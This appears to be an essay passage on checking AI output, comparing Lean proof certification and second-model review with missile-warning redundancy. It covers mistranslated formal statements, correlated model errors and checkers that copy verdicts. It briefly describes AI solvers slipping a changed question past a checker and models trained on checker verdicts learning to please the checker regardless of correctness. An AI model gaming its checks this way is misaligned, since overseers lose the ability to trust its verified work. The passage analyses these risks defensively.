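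The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had not yet worked through the AI's proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026). He believed it because the proof assistant Lean had certified it and human experts had gone over it and understood it. In 2019 he had written about an earlier attempted proof, by other means, that turned out to be wrong.

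Lean and the experts complement each other as radar and satellites do. Lean checks every step of a long proof equally strictly, however plausible the step looks, but it cannot check whether the formal statement is the conjecture that people care about. The experts can judge that, though they might overlook a gap in the proof.

If someone translating the conjecture into Lean had let the bound depend on n, the number of bits, the statement would have been easy to prove. A standard inequality already guarantees that some bit has an influence of at least 4v/n. Lean would correctly accept a short proof of that, but the proof wouldn't settle the conjecture, because the difficulty is in proving a bound that holds however many bits there are.

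Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a mistranslation on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the requirement that the primes sum to the target with a requirement that their sum minus the target equal zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 meet the new requirement for every even number from 6 upwards. The proof correctly passed six kernel checks, since the altered statement was true, but that statement was not Goldbach's conjecture.

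Six kernels could not help because they all checked the same statement, but additional kernels do guard against faults in the checking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, points out that Lean has had such a bug. Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for judging proofs from untrusted sources, lets a user also run a proof through a second kernel, so that a false proof is accepted only if both are wrong. NORAD applied the same reasoning when it sent its warnings through a backup computer with different hardware and software. The two kernels still follow the same logical rules, just as the 27 student programs followed the same specification, so their errors may not be fully independent.

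Comparator also deals with part of the translation problem. The person who wants the proof writes the statement in one file, and the solver supplies the proof in another. The tool confirms that both files concern the same statement and that the solver has added no assumptions, so the solver can't quietly change the question. This does not help if the person wrote the wrong question or left part of it for the solver to fill in. For example, a solver asked whether a conjecture is true or false can enter the conjecture itself as the answer and prove that it is equivalent to itself. Comparator's instructions therefore require a further check, possibly by a human, whenever the solver supplies a definition.

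Systems that translate mathematics into Lean divide the work similarly. *CausalSmith* (2026) uses two models to compare each formal statement with the intended claim, without reference to the earlier review. *M2F* (2026) leaves the final decision on the statements to a human expert because reviewing models can share the same failures. Using a human expert is safer where the statement is short enough to read. The expert must also read the definitions behind it, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

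Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) also object, in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so Lean's acceptance is little evidence about the written version. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. This is no reason to doubt the theorem if the formal statement is faithful, because any valid proof is enough to establish it. But a reader who wants to learn from the written argument still needs someone to check it.

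People do not always carry out these human checks. Xena counts 722 papers in the collection of mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 per cent of them with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Nobody has yet systematically run the tests that Xena recommends for AI-written Lean code on the papers that include it.

### Where the comparison with missile warning fails

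Infrared sensors can detect a missile's heat, and radar can detect its solid body. Most of what people ask language models to produce leaves no such physical traces. A summary can be compared with the original document and a quotation with its source, but an essay, a piece of advice or a judgement about which of two plans is better has no similar reference. For these, the only second source is often another opinion, from a person or a model.

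Forecasts are an intermediate case, because the event eventually shows whether the forecast was right. Until then, a second model adds little confirmation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Waiting for the event resembles the Soviet plan to wait for nuclear explosions. The confirmation is excellent, but it comes too late for anyone who had to act on the forecast.

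Independence is also easier to lose when one model checks another. An early-warning radar receives its own echoes whatever the satellite has reported, but a model that checks an answer usually sees that answer, often with the first model's reasoning and a verdict that it is correct. If the checker adopts that verdict half the time, the effect is the same as skipping half the checks, and 5.5 per cent of the answers are wrong and unchallenged. Part of its agreement is then copied rather than independent, as with the false figures that one NORAD computer sent to several screens, or the verdict of a single model that reads all the sensors.

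A checker can examine work without seeing an earlier verdict on it. The proof assistant Lean reads a proof but applies its own rules to every step. A model can solve a problem before seeing the other model's answer, or review a program without knowing whether an earlier reviewer approved it. These arrangements prevent copying, but not mistakes that the two models would have made separately.

Attacks are so rare that a warning centre needs overwhelming evidence before it believes one, whereas a model's answers may be wrong one time in ten, so a modest check helps a model's user more than it helps a warning officer. In the worked example, when an independent second model agrees with an answer, the chance that the answer is wrong falls from 10 per cent to 1.2 per cent. But NORAD evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979 and could hold a conference on each. A company that collects 10,000 answers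 a day from the same two models would have 1,800 disagreements a day to settle, and might be tempted to choose a checker that disagrees less often.

Sensors also check a matter of fact, whether a missile is in flight. The agents in the sepsis task had to weigh missed cases against cost. No second source could measure the right balance, so somebody had to decide it, and two models that agreed might only have shared a preference.

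Finally, an AI model can adapt to the check on its output, whereas sunlight on a cloud that sets off a false alarm in a satellite does not adapt to the radar. Developers often train models on the verdicts of automatic checkers, and a model trained this way may learn to produce answers that its checker accepts, whether or not they are right. After enough training, the checker's approval is weak evidence that an answer is right, even if the checker was independent at the start. Developers who want an independent second source need to keep at least one check out of the training.
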